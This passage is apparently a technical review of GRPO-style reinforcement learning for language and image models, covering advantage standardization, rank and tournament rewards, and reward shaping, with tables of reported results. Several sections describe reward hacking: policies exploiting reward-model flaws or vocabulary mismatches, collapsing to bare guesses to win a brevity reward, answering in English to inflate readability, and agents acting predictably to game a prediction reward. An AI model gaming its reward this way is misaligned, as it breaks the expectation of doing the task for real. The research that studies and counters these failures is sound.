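$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p = 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

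By the chain rule, the average update is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO with large groups therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of that quantity across prompts, while training without the division does so on the average success rate.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that other popular methods also do gradient ascent on some increasing function of $p$. For example, fine-tuning only on the correct samples comes close to gradient ascent on $\log p$. On a single prompt, all these functions have the same best policy, which always answers correctly. The same is true with many prompts if the model can solve all of them. If it can't, or if training stops early, the choice of function determines which prompts improve at the expense of others. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other rescaling,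 to $p$ itself.

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is largest on the easiest and hardest prompts, but the gradient of $p$ is usually small there, so GRPO doesn't necessarily make its largest updates on them. If one parameter sets the log odds of success, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, so GRPO's update has size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at 50 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update shrink more slowly away from 50 percent. At 5 percent success, the update is 44 percent of its maximum size with the division and 19 percent without it.

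Ordinary group sizes weaken the effect further. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates the effect using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent account for 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because such prompts mostly produce groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

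### When silence works as a stopping rule

A group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1 percent when the policy succeeds half the time, 66 percent when it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 92 percent when it succeeds 99 percent of the time. A prompt gradually drops out of training as the policy masters it. If the policy later gets worse at that prompt, wrong answers reappear and the updates resume.

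With an exact checker, this is a good stopping rule for individual prompts. The constrained RLHF method of Moskovitz and colleagues needed preliminary runs to find where each reward stopped being useful. Here the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold, because a correct answer can't become more correct. But the rule depends on the checker's accuracy. If the policy finds a wrong answer that the checker accepts, a group full of such answers also gives no training signal, so it doesn't push the policy away from that answer.

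The rule also provides no learning signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. On Big-Math, this would happen in 44 percent of groups of eight and 17 percent of groups of 64. For about 11 percent of the problems, Llama-3.1-8B's 64 recorded attempts were either all right or all wrong. A variant called DAPO discards groups with no signal and samples more to replace them, which avoids wasting updates but requires extra computation.

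Another remedy is to use a fixed reference. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared advantage formulas on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using groups of four answers. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points over the untrained model. Giving every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 did much better, because groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong still contributed to training. Increasing the group size to eight recovered much of the lost learning but did not close the gap between the two methods.

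This is evidence for an absolute reference, but it doesn't show that the relative one has a worse objective. Subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from the original rewards and doubling the result gives the rewards of +1 and −1. By the baseline proof, their average update is $2\nabla p$, while subtracting the mean of four answers gives $0.75\nabla p$. Both average updates point in the direction that increases the success rate, so the advantage must come from the size or noise of the updates. Larger steps may not fully explain it, since Fontana and colleagues show that AdamW, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, largely cancels a uniform rescaling of rewards when there is no KL penalty.

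The stopping rule fails when rewards are continuous and noisy, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny random differences between equally good answers into advantages of around 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* proves that, without the constant $\epsilon$, the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose rewards aren't all equal. When the differences within a group are mostly noise, the group still produces a full-sized update, but in a random direction.

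Purely random errors mostly cancel over many groups, though they still slow training. A consistent quirk, such as a slight preference for longer answers, does not cancel, and training reinforces it at full strength on exactly those prompts where the policy has nothing left to learn. The same problem affects image generators whose candidate pictures score almost the same. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, rather than of each group, keeps the advantages in near-tied groups small.

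The loss of scale also changes the policy that training settles on. In ordinary RLHF, with a fixed reward model and a KL penalty, a slightly better answer ends up slightly more likely. Vojnovic and Yun show that when a question has two possible answers and groups are large, the policy GRPO settles on depends on the penalty's strength but not on the size of the reward gap, so an answer that is better by 0.01 gets the same boost as one that is better by 1.

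### The dispute over the division

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") in 2025. It keeps the mean subtraction but drops the division by the standard deviation, which they consider a bias because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than medium ones. They also dropped the division of each answer's advantage by its length, which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes was part of the original GRPO. Fontana and colleagues explain that dividing by length gives short, successful answers an outsized influence on the opening tokens that many answers share, which nudges the policy toward brevity even when length is unrelated to quality.

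The arcsine derivation shows that dividing by the standard deviation weights prompts by difficulty. Whether this is a bias depends on the goal. If the goal is the highest average success rate, the division makes training optimize something slightly different. But a developer may also want to favor hard prompts, and the simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* suggests the division can help with those. It used 6,000 artificial prompts with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. However, each prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could neither help nor harm another. The simulation therefore leaves out conflict between prompts, which is what would make the weighting harmful. Some of the lead may also come from larger updates,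 because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. An optimizer should take small steps where the objective curves sharply and can take larger ones where it is nearly flat. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The objective is therefore nearly flat on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and the division enlarges the steps on those prompts.

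Their convergence proof bounds how large the gradient can still be after a given number of updates. GRPO's bound is the bound for undivided training multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. It is tighter when that average is below 0.4, which for a single prompt means a success rate below 20 or above 80 percent. On a set of prompts that the policy solves about half the time, GRPO's bound is looser. Both bounds describe the worst case, so a tighter one doesn't guarantee faster training.

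The proof also assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and updates for different prompts that don't interfere with each other. Ge and colleagues checked the last assumption during training and found that the updates were nearly independent at first but increasingly affected each other.

Their experiments support a limited version of the claim. On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy was higher with the division than without it, by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. The gap then narrowed. At 7 billion parameters, three runs showed no detectable difference, but they used problems the model could mostly solve already. In a single run on harder problems, the methods ranked in the same order as with the small model. In a 2025 version of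 the paper, Ge and colleagues wrote that the division "consistently improves stability and convergence". In the later version, they write that it helps when prompts vary in difficulty and many remain unsolved.

The later paper introduces a variant called IS-GRPO, which kept a small lead over the other methods on the 7-billion-parameter model. It picks prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by that same standard deviation. On average the two cancel, so IS-GRPO optimizes the plain success rate. The defenders' strongest method therefore keeps the adaptive steps but removes the difficulty weighting that the Dr. GRPO paper objected to. This suggests that the two camps disagree less than it seems, because the adaptive step size can be useful without the arcsine objective.

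A third argument concerns the mean subtraction, which both camps keep. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's true advantage as its reward minus the policy's real success rate $p$. The paper proves that GRPO underestimates the true advantage on hard prompts and overestimates it on easy ones, and concludes that the policy learns too little from the hard ones.

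The theorem is correct, but it only covers mixed groups. If the policy solves a prompt 10 percent of the time, a wrong answer's true advantage is −0.1. With groups of eight and no division by the standard deviation, its estimated advantage in mixed groups averages −0.168, which is too low, consistent with the theorem. But 48 percent of wrong answers are in groups with no correct answers, where the estimate is 0, which is too high. Over all groups, the estimate averages −0.0875, exactly seven eighths of the true value. The ratio is the same for correct answers, whose estimated advantage averages 0.7875 against a true advantage of 0.9.

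This is the factor $(G-1)/G$ that Lambert derived, and it is the same at every level of difficulty. *Le Critique* (2026) likewise treats it as a harmless rescaling. Yang and colleagues argue that silent groups can be left out because they don't change the policy. Each silent group does contribute zero, but those zeros still count toward the average update.

Yang and colleagues also propose a correction that tracks the policy's recent accuracy across batches. On prompts harder than this running level, it strengthens updates toward correct answers and weakens updates away from wrong ones. The correction improved results on five math benchmarks, which is a reason to consider it, but the gains could come from giving hard prompts extra weight, even if the original baseline was not biased.

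### When one objective crowds out another

The dispute above concerns one exact reward, but developers often add several rewards together. How much each reward varies within a group then determines which ones the policy learns to increase. *MO-GRPO* shows that when rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the final advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 5, the total's is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A policy that increases only the second reward can gain almost as much advantage as one that increases both.

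The researchers tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, whose scores varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the policy avoided difficult Japanese words by returning an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

The paper's fix, also called MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward separately before adding them. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that took no part in training, compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model, so a 50 percent win rate is a tie.

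| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

Crowding out doesn't always make a policy worse overall, since GRPO lowered overall translation quality only for Llama. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did somewhat better in these tests but had the same weakness. The main cause is therefore the adding of the rewards, which happens before any division.

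Giving rewards equal influence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on math with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-4B got at least one of four attempts right 63 percent of the time. After training on the two rewards combined, it did so only 22 percent of the time with GRPO, 21 percent with Dr. GRPO and 22 percent with MO-GRPO. With all three methods, the average response shrank to nine tokens, which is a bare guess. Short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, so the policy learned to be brief first and stopped solving problems.

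Standardization can undo the effect of giving brevity a small weight, such as 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness. When none of the eight answers to a hard prompt is correct, each reward is either 0 or 0.1. If only one answer is short, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as if brevity had full weight. With these weights, Qwen3-4B still collapsed to nine-token guesses.

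Group statistics cause only part of this failure. In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, an exact policy gradient without any standardization also favors the easier reward. With standardization, giving that reward a small weight no longer keeps its influence small on the hardest prompts. Their solution is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. This reached 58 percent with responses averaging 175 tokens, compared with 310 for correctness-only training.

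### When one score distorts the whole group

One faulty score can also change the advantage of every other answer in its group. Suppose seven answers have accurate scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and the eighth deserves 0.4. The best answer's advantage is then 1.60. If the eighth answer instead exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10, the group's mean rises to 1.6 and its standard deviation to 3.18. The eighth answer's advantage is then 2.64, and the advantage of the answer that scored 0.7 falls to −0.28. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that extreme reward-model scores can flip the signs of ordinary answers' advantages like this.

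The flipped signs do little lasting harm. By the baseline proof, shifting the mean doesn't change the average update, so the unwarranted pushes on honest answers largely cancel over many groups. The larger standard deviation does lasting harm because it shrinks the gaps between honest answers. The best and worst honest answers are 3.2 apart in advantage without the exploit, but only 0.19 apart with it, so the policy learns almost nothing about real differences in quality from any group containing an exploit.

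*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why reducing a suspicious answer's advantage after computing it isn't enough. If seven answers score 0 and one gets an unsupported positive score, the advantages are −0.38 and 2.65, however large that score is. Multiplying the suspicious answer's advantage by 0.1 reduces it to 0.26 but leaves the other seven at −0.38. The method instead scores each answer in two ways, treats disagreement between the scores as a sign of unreliability, and gives unreliable answers less weight when computing the group's center and spread. In the same example, a reliability of 0.1 limits the suspicious answer's advantage to 0.1 and the others' to about 0.014 in size.

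In the experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to answer medical questions, with sixteen answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), and both methods used that score for training. STAR-GRPO added a second score from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged the answers without the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the trained policies but had no influence on training.

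| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited in training but not by the judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO scored slightly lower than plain GRPO on the training reward but higher with the independent judge, as expected if reward hacking had decreased. Most of the gap remained, though. STAR-GRPO also had a second evaluator that plain GRPO lacked, so the improvement may come as much from the extra information as from the repaired group statistics.

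In a second experiment, the policy could exploit a mismatch between its token vocabulary and the reward model's. GRPO raised the faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, and its responses grew until they hit the length limit. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but here it was trained on the corrected score, so the result is weak evidence of how much the group statistics contributed.

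## Replacing scores with rankings in image generation and open-ended tasks

A trainer can stop one extreme score from distorting its group by replacing the scores with their order, so that a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Several research teams have done this for tasks without an exact checker, such as generating images, planning trips and writing research reports. Most were worried that dividing by the standard deviation turns near-ties into full-sized advantages.

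### The "illusory advantage"

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators trained with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for models that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The generator makes several images for each prompt, and a pointwise reward model scores each image on its own to provide the rewards. Scores kept rising during training while the pictures got worse. With HPSv2, a reward model that predicts human preferences, image quality collapsed at around step 160 and colors became severely oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, images gradually became unnaturally dark.

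Wang and colleagues call the cause an illusory advantage. Images made from the same prompt look alike, so a pointwise model gives them nearly the same score. Let $\Delta r_i$ be image $i$'s score minus the group mean, and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Delta r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right].$$

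They conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so a tiny $\sigma$ lets meaningless differences drive large updates.

This overstates the effect, because $\Delta r_i$ shrinks along with $\sigma$, so a near-tied group gets an update of ordinary size rather than an unusually large one. That is still a flaw, but it is a flaw of a relative method. Wang and colleagues describe their target as maximizing absolute scores, yet their own formula first standardizes those scores within the group.

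The baselines may not have had this flaw. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each group. If Wang and colleagues trained their baselines with that default, the illusory advantage can't explain the damage to their images.

### Win rates within the group

Pref-GRPO has a judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, pick the better image from every pair in a group. Each image's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins:

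$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,].$$

The trainer then standardizes these win rates like any other GRPO reward.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. They tested it on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 separate prompts. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image matches its prompt. GenEval is an older benchmark of the same kind. PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic are image-quality models that the team did not use in training.

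| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

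Pref-GRPO came first on every measure. Its largest gains over training on UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (47 versus 34) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (44 versus 32).

The model trained on HPSv2 scores produced visibly oversaturated images but still beat the untrained model on all three image-quality metrics, so these metrics evidently don't penalize oversaturation. The evidence that Pref-GRPO prevents it comes mainly from sample images, which keep FLUX.1-dev's original look.

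### Separating the ranking from the judge

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates, but it also uses a new judge that compares two images side by side. To separate the effects of these changes, Wang and colleagues tested a version that kept UnifiedReward's scores and converted them into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. On UniGenBench, this conversion added 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14. The conversion therefore accounts for about 12 percent of the total improvement over raw scores on UniGenBench. On GenEval, it accounts for about a quarter.

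Wang and colleagues still call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because the drift toward dark images largely disappeared when they ranked UnifiedReward's scores. They may be right, since a prompt-following benchmark could miss a change in brightness, but the evidence is again mainly visual. The model trained directly on UnifiedReward's scores also ended with a lower UnifiedReward score on the test prompts (3.14) than the model trained on win rates computed from those scores (3.20), which fits their view. If direct training had only over-optimized the score, the directly trained model should have ended higher.

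Ranking does not remove a reward model's consistent biases, however. When scores are converted into wins, the image with the highest score in a group also has the highest win rate. If the reward model consistently favors darker images, the policy still gains by darkening its images. Wang and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO's robustness by flipping a random 10 percent of the judge's choices, which lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.92. But random errors tend to cancel over many groups, so this test does not show robustness to a consistent bias, which accumulates.

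### Full-strength updates from tiny differences

Whenever a judge puts eight images in a strict order, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.327, which gives advantages of ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53. These advantages are the same whether the eight images are nearly identical or very different.

With the mean and standard deviation fixed, standardization only shifts and rescales the reward by constants. The comparison between images instead happens in the reward, because an image's win rate is defined relative to the other images in its group.

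Win rates vary more within a group than scores do, which is why Wang and colleagues argue that they help, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, illustrate the illusory advantage with two groups of four evenly spaced scores, one spread ten times as widely as the other. Like the weak and strong groups tabulated earlier, both standardize to the same four advantages. Converting either group to win rates before standardizing gives the same four again, so using win rates makes no difference in this example.

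Ranking makes a difference when scores are unevenly spaced. Suppose seven images score 0.300 to 0.306 in steps of 0.001, and an eighth scores 0.340. Standardized scores give the top image an advantage of 2.62 and the others advantages between −0.62 and −0.13. Ranking reduces the top image's advantage to 1.53 and spreads the others from −1.53 to 1.09. This limits the influence of one extreme score but gives more weight to differences of a thousandth.

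Ranking also removes the stopping rule that GRPO has with right-or-wrong rewards, where a group produces no update once every answer is correct. If the judge must choose a winner in every pair, a group of eight images always produces an update, because the 28 comparisons give 28 wins, which eight images cannot share equally. Allowing ties would help, because if every pair tied, the rewards would be equal and the group would produce no update.

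The harm this does depends on the judge. Random choices between equally good images only add noise, but a slight, consistent bias toward dark images can keep shaping the policy long after real improvement has ended. The reward curve won't show this, because win rates in a group without ties always average one half. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward language-model answers for winning tournaments within their group. They write that their reward curve "cannot be used as a reliable convergence indicator" and measure progress on a separate benchmark instead.

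In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) defend discarding the size of score differences because they expect reward models, which learn from pairwise comparisons, to be better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them. But ranking also discards information, since a gap near zero is the model's estimate that the two answers are about equally likely to be preferred.

Choi and colleagues' method spaces advantages evenly from −2 to 2. With the same reward model, it beat GRPO on summarization and chat, reaching GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps. With eight answers per prompt, its average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, and the policy moved away from its starting point faster. Some of the speed-up may therefore have come from stronger optimization rather than from using ranks.

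### Other explanations for the damaged images

Sun and colleagues agree that near-ties are a problem but propose almost the opposite remedy. They divide by the batch's standard deviation and raise the size of each mean-subtracted score to a power above one, so that large gaps count for more and tiny gaps for less. They compared this with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to images, using the same reward models. DanceGRPO lowered FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while their method raised it to 0.67. This supports the view that exaggerating tiny score differences does harm and suggests that a trainer can avoid that harm without discarding score differences. Their method still left the model slightly worse on long prompts than it was before this training.

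Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) give a more physical explanation for the excess contrast and strange lighting in *NormGuard*. At each step, a flow-based image model computes a velocity, the direction and speed at which to change the picture. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reward training raised this speed by 5 to 15 percent. They calculate that a uniform increase of a small fraction $\delta$ raises the energy of the model's internal version of the image by about $2\delta$. This gives the finished picture boosted contrast, over-sharp edges and unnatural white balance.

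One of the three training methods they tested was DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse image, so learning from comparisons doesn't prevent the problem. Their remedy penalizes speeds above the frozen original model's, which brings back a fixed reference. It improved image quality, as judged by language models that can view images, and kept most of the reward gain.

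Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, also saw pairwise training damage images. They argue that it can push a model outside the range of pictures it learned to make, partly because the training formula pushes the model away from the losing image without specifying where it should go. They add a term that anchors the model to the winning image. These two papers show that pairwise preferences don't always prevent such damage, but not that Pref-GRPO fails, because neither tested win rates within a group.

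### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

If most of Pref-GRPO's gain came from its judge, it matters whether judges are generally better at comparing answers than at scoring them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language-model judges against a known reward, and both were more accurate when comparing. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half the pairs within a checkpoint were tied, compared with fewer than 3 percent when it ranked the same items.

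Comparing outputs with a fixed opponent gives little information when the opponent is far better than the policy. During development, *QUEST* (2026), a system that trains research agents, first scored reports individually, and about half received nearly full marks. It then compared each report with one written by a teacher model, but the agent lost almost every time, so its reward stayed near zero. Comparing outputs from the same policy avoids this problem because they are usually close in quality.

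*Tournament-GRPO* tested several kinds of reward with one judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports and evaluated it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. The untrained model scored 32.1. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardizes each criterion's score separately before combining the scores.

| Reward | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
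| One overall score, without dividing by the spread | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Scores on separate criteria | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Pairwise win rates | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |

Training on one overall score helped at first, but the model then fell back to its untrained level. When the scores were not divided by their spread, the model learned less but did not decline, which fits the explanation that the division exaggerates small differences between nearly tied scores. Training with GDPO on absolute scores also kept improving the model and ended level with training on pairwise win rates, so continued improvement did not require comparison.

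The best of the ten tournament settings scored 55.1, but their average was only about a point above GDPO, and scores went as low as 46.0 with no obvious pattern. The same model judged reports during training and in the final test, which could favor any method that learned to write reports that this model rates highly.

### ArenaRL's tournaments

Comparing every pair takes much more computation as groups grow. When Wang and colleagues doubled the group size from eight to sixteen, the number of judge requests per training step rose from 112 to 480, and the time to compute rewards rose from 7 to 22 seconds. Each comparison also takes more computation for agents that search the web or plan trips, because their outputs are much longer.

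In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a tournament for such agents that takes less compute. They had noticed that as an agent improves, its attempts at a task become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge rescored the same attempt, its scores varied about as much as they did between different attempts.

The method first generates one attempt, the anchor, by greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. It then samples the remaining attempts at random and compares each with the anchor to get a preliminary order, or seeding. A knockout tournament pairs the top seed with the bottom seed and so on, so that strong attempts are less likely to eliminate each other early. The judge compares each pair in both orders, because language models can favor whichever answer comes first.

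An attempt's final rank depends on how far it advanced, with average scores breaking ties. The reward falls in equal steps from 1 for the winner to 0 for last place, as in a strict Pref-GRPO ranking, so ArenaRL also updates at full strength even when the attempts are close in quality. The anchor changes as the policy learns, so it isn't a fixed standard either.

Zhang and colleagues compared five formats with groups of eight, starting from Qwen3-8B after supervised training on example trips. The win rates below come from their Open-Travel benchmark, where two language models compare the agent's plans with a fixed set of plans by stronger models. The starting model had a win rate of 16.4 percent.

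| Tournament format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with random pairing | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. Increasing the group size to sixteen raised its win rate to 41.8 percent, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4 percent. On research tasks, ArenaRL produced a valid answer 99 percent of the time and GRPO 17 percent. Counting only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer, ArenaRL won 64.3 percent of comparisons and GRPO 25.2 percent.

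These results don't isolate the effect of ranking, because ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge received only final answers. One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, had also made the comparisons used in training. In a separate check, the automatic evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9 percent of the time.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides a fairer comparison of several methods on Open-Travel, using groups of sixteen and the same training judge. GRPO and Pref-GRPO began with supervised training, while ArenaRL and ArenaFlow did not.

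| Method | What the judge reads | Judge calls for eight groups | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One final answer | 128 | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers | 960 | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | Two full attempts | 240 | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow | Two full attempts | 248 | 55.4% |

GRPO and Pref-GRPO differ here mainly in that GRPO's judge scores answers, while Pref-GRPO's judge compares them. Comparing answers nearly doubled the win rate. Wang and colleagues' image experiment suggests that the gain comes from direct comparison, because ranking existing scores helped little there, while using a judge that made direct comparisons helped much more.

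ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's ranking but gets more information from each comparison. The judge identifies the steps that decided the result, and in attempts with a positive advantage, training can give those steps up to twice as much weight. The judge also extracts reusable strategies, which the system stores and provides to the agent on later tasks. Removing this memory lowered the win rate from 55.4 to 41.2 percent, and removing only the extra weight on decisive steps lowered it to 48.6 percent.

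## Reward paid for the change between successive steps or attempts

A trainer can also compare an output with one the same policy produced moments earlier in the same game or conversation, and base the reward on the difference. The trainer might reward an agent for ending each step closer to its goal than it started, or a chatbot for improving on its first answer. Whether this changes what the policy learns depends on where the earlier score comes from and which actions get credit for the improvement.

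### Differences that cancel

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner whose real reward comes rarely. A robot that earns reward only for reaching a door learns slowly, so its designer might add a small reward for every step toward the door. If steps away from the door carry no penalty, the robot can collect reward forever by walking in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays

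$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of final states to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount is the same for every policy starting from $s_0$, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

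The same cancellation from any step $t$ to the end leaves $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is fixed before the policy chooses its action and so acts as a baseline. This holds only if the trainer credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. If the trainer credits an action only with its immediate reward, that credit includes the gain from a high $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ but not the matching loss one step later.

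Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't get those rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. Shaping of this kind therefore changes the learner's starting point while keeping the original goal.

*ProCredit* (2026) uses the idea for language-model agents that work over many turns. Checks measure how much of the task is done, and each turn earns reward in proportion to the change. Unlike Ng and colleagues' method, *ProCredit* doesn't set the final potential to zero, so an attempt's total reward includes its final progress minus its initial progress. All attempts at a task start from the same point, so this part of the total is an absolute reward for final progress, spread across the turns.

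### Agents that learned to be predictable

The proof assumes that the potential depends only on the state. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a reward whose potential scored the policy's own outputs. The main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent earned 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and nothing for failing. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent earned

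$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

These rewards telescope to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is at most 0.1, or 1 percent of the reward for success. Although this total is small, Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. $\Phi_0$ is the score of the policy's own first prediction, so the policy can increase its total by making a bad first prediction. It can also raise $\Phi_T$ by ending somewhere easy to predict.

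The study had 74 training runs, and Wang registered predictions for the relevant runs before they finished. All eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's usual standardization collapsed, across both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. The ALFWorld agents ended with near-perfect predictions and almost no task success. In the main run, which used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, success rose to 34 percent by step 25, began falling around step 45 and reached zero at step 85.

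Wang replayed episodes from a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent. But it made fewer invalid moves. The paper's title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room.

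The reward for *change* in accuracy produced constant, perfect accuracy, even though constant accuracy earns nothing. This happened because the trainer treated each step as a separate sample with its own prediction reward. A good prediction at step $t$ raised that step's reward, while the higher starting point counted against step $t+1$. Since $\Phi_{t-1}$ was fixed by the time the policy acted, it was only a baseline, and the policy was in effect rewarded for accuracy itself. The agent's actions also affected what it saw next, so it could become more accurate by doing predictable things.

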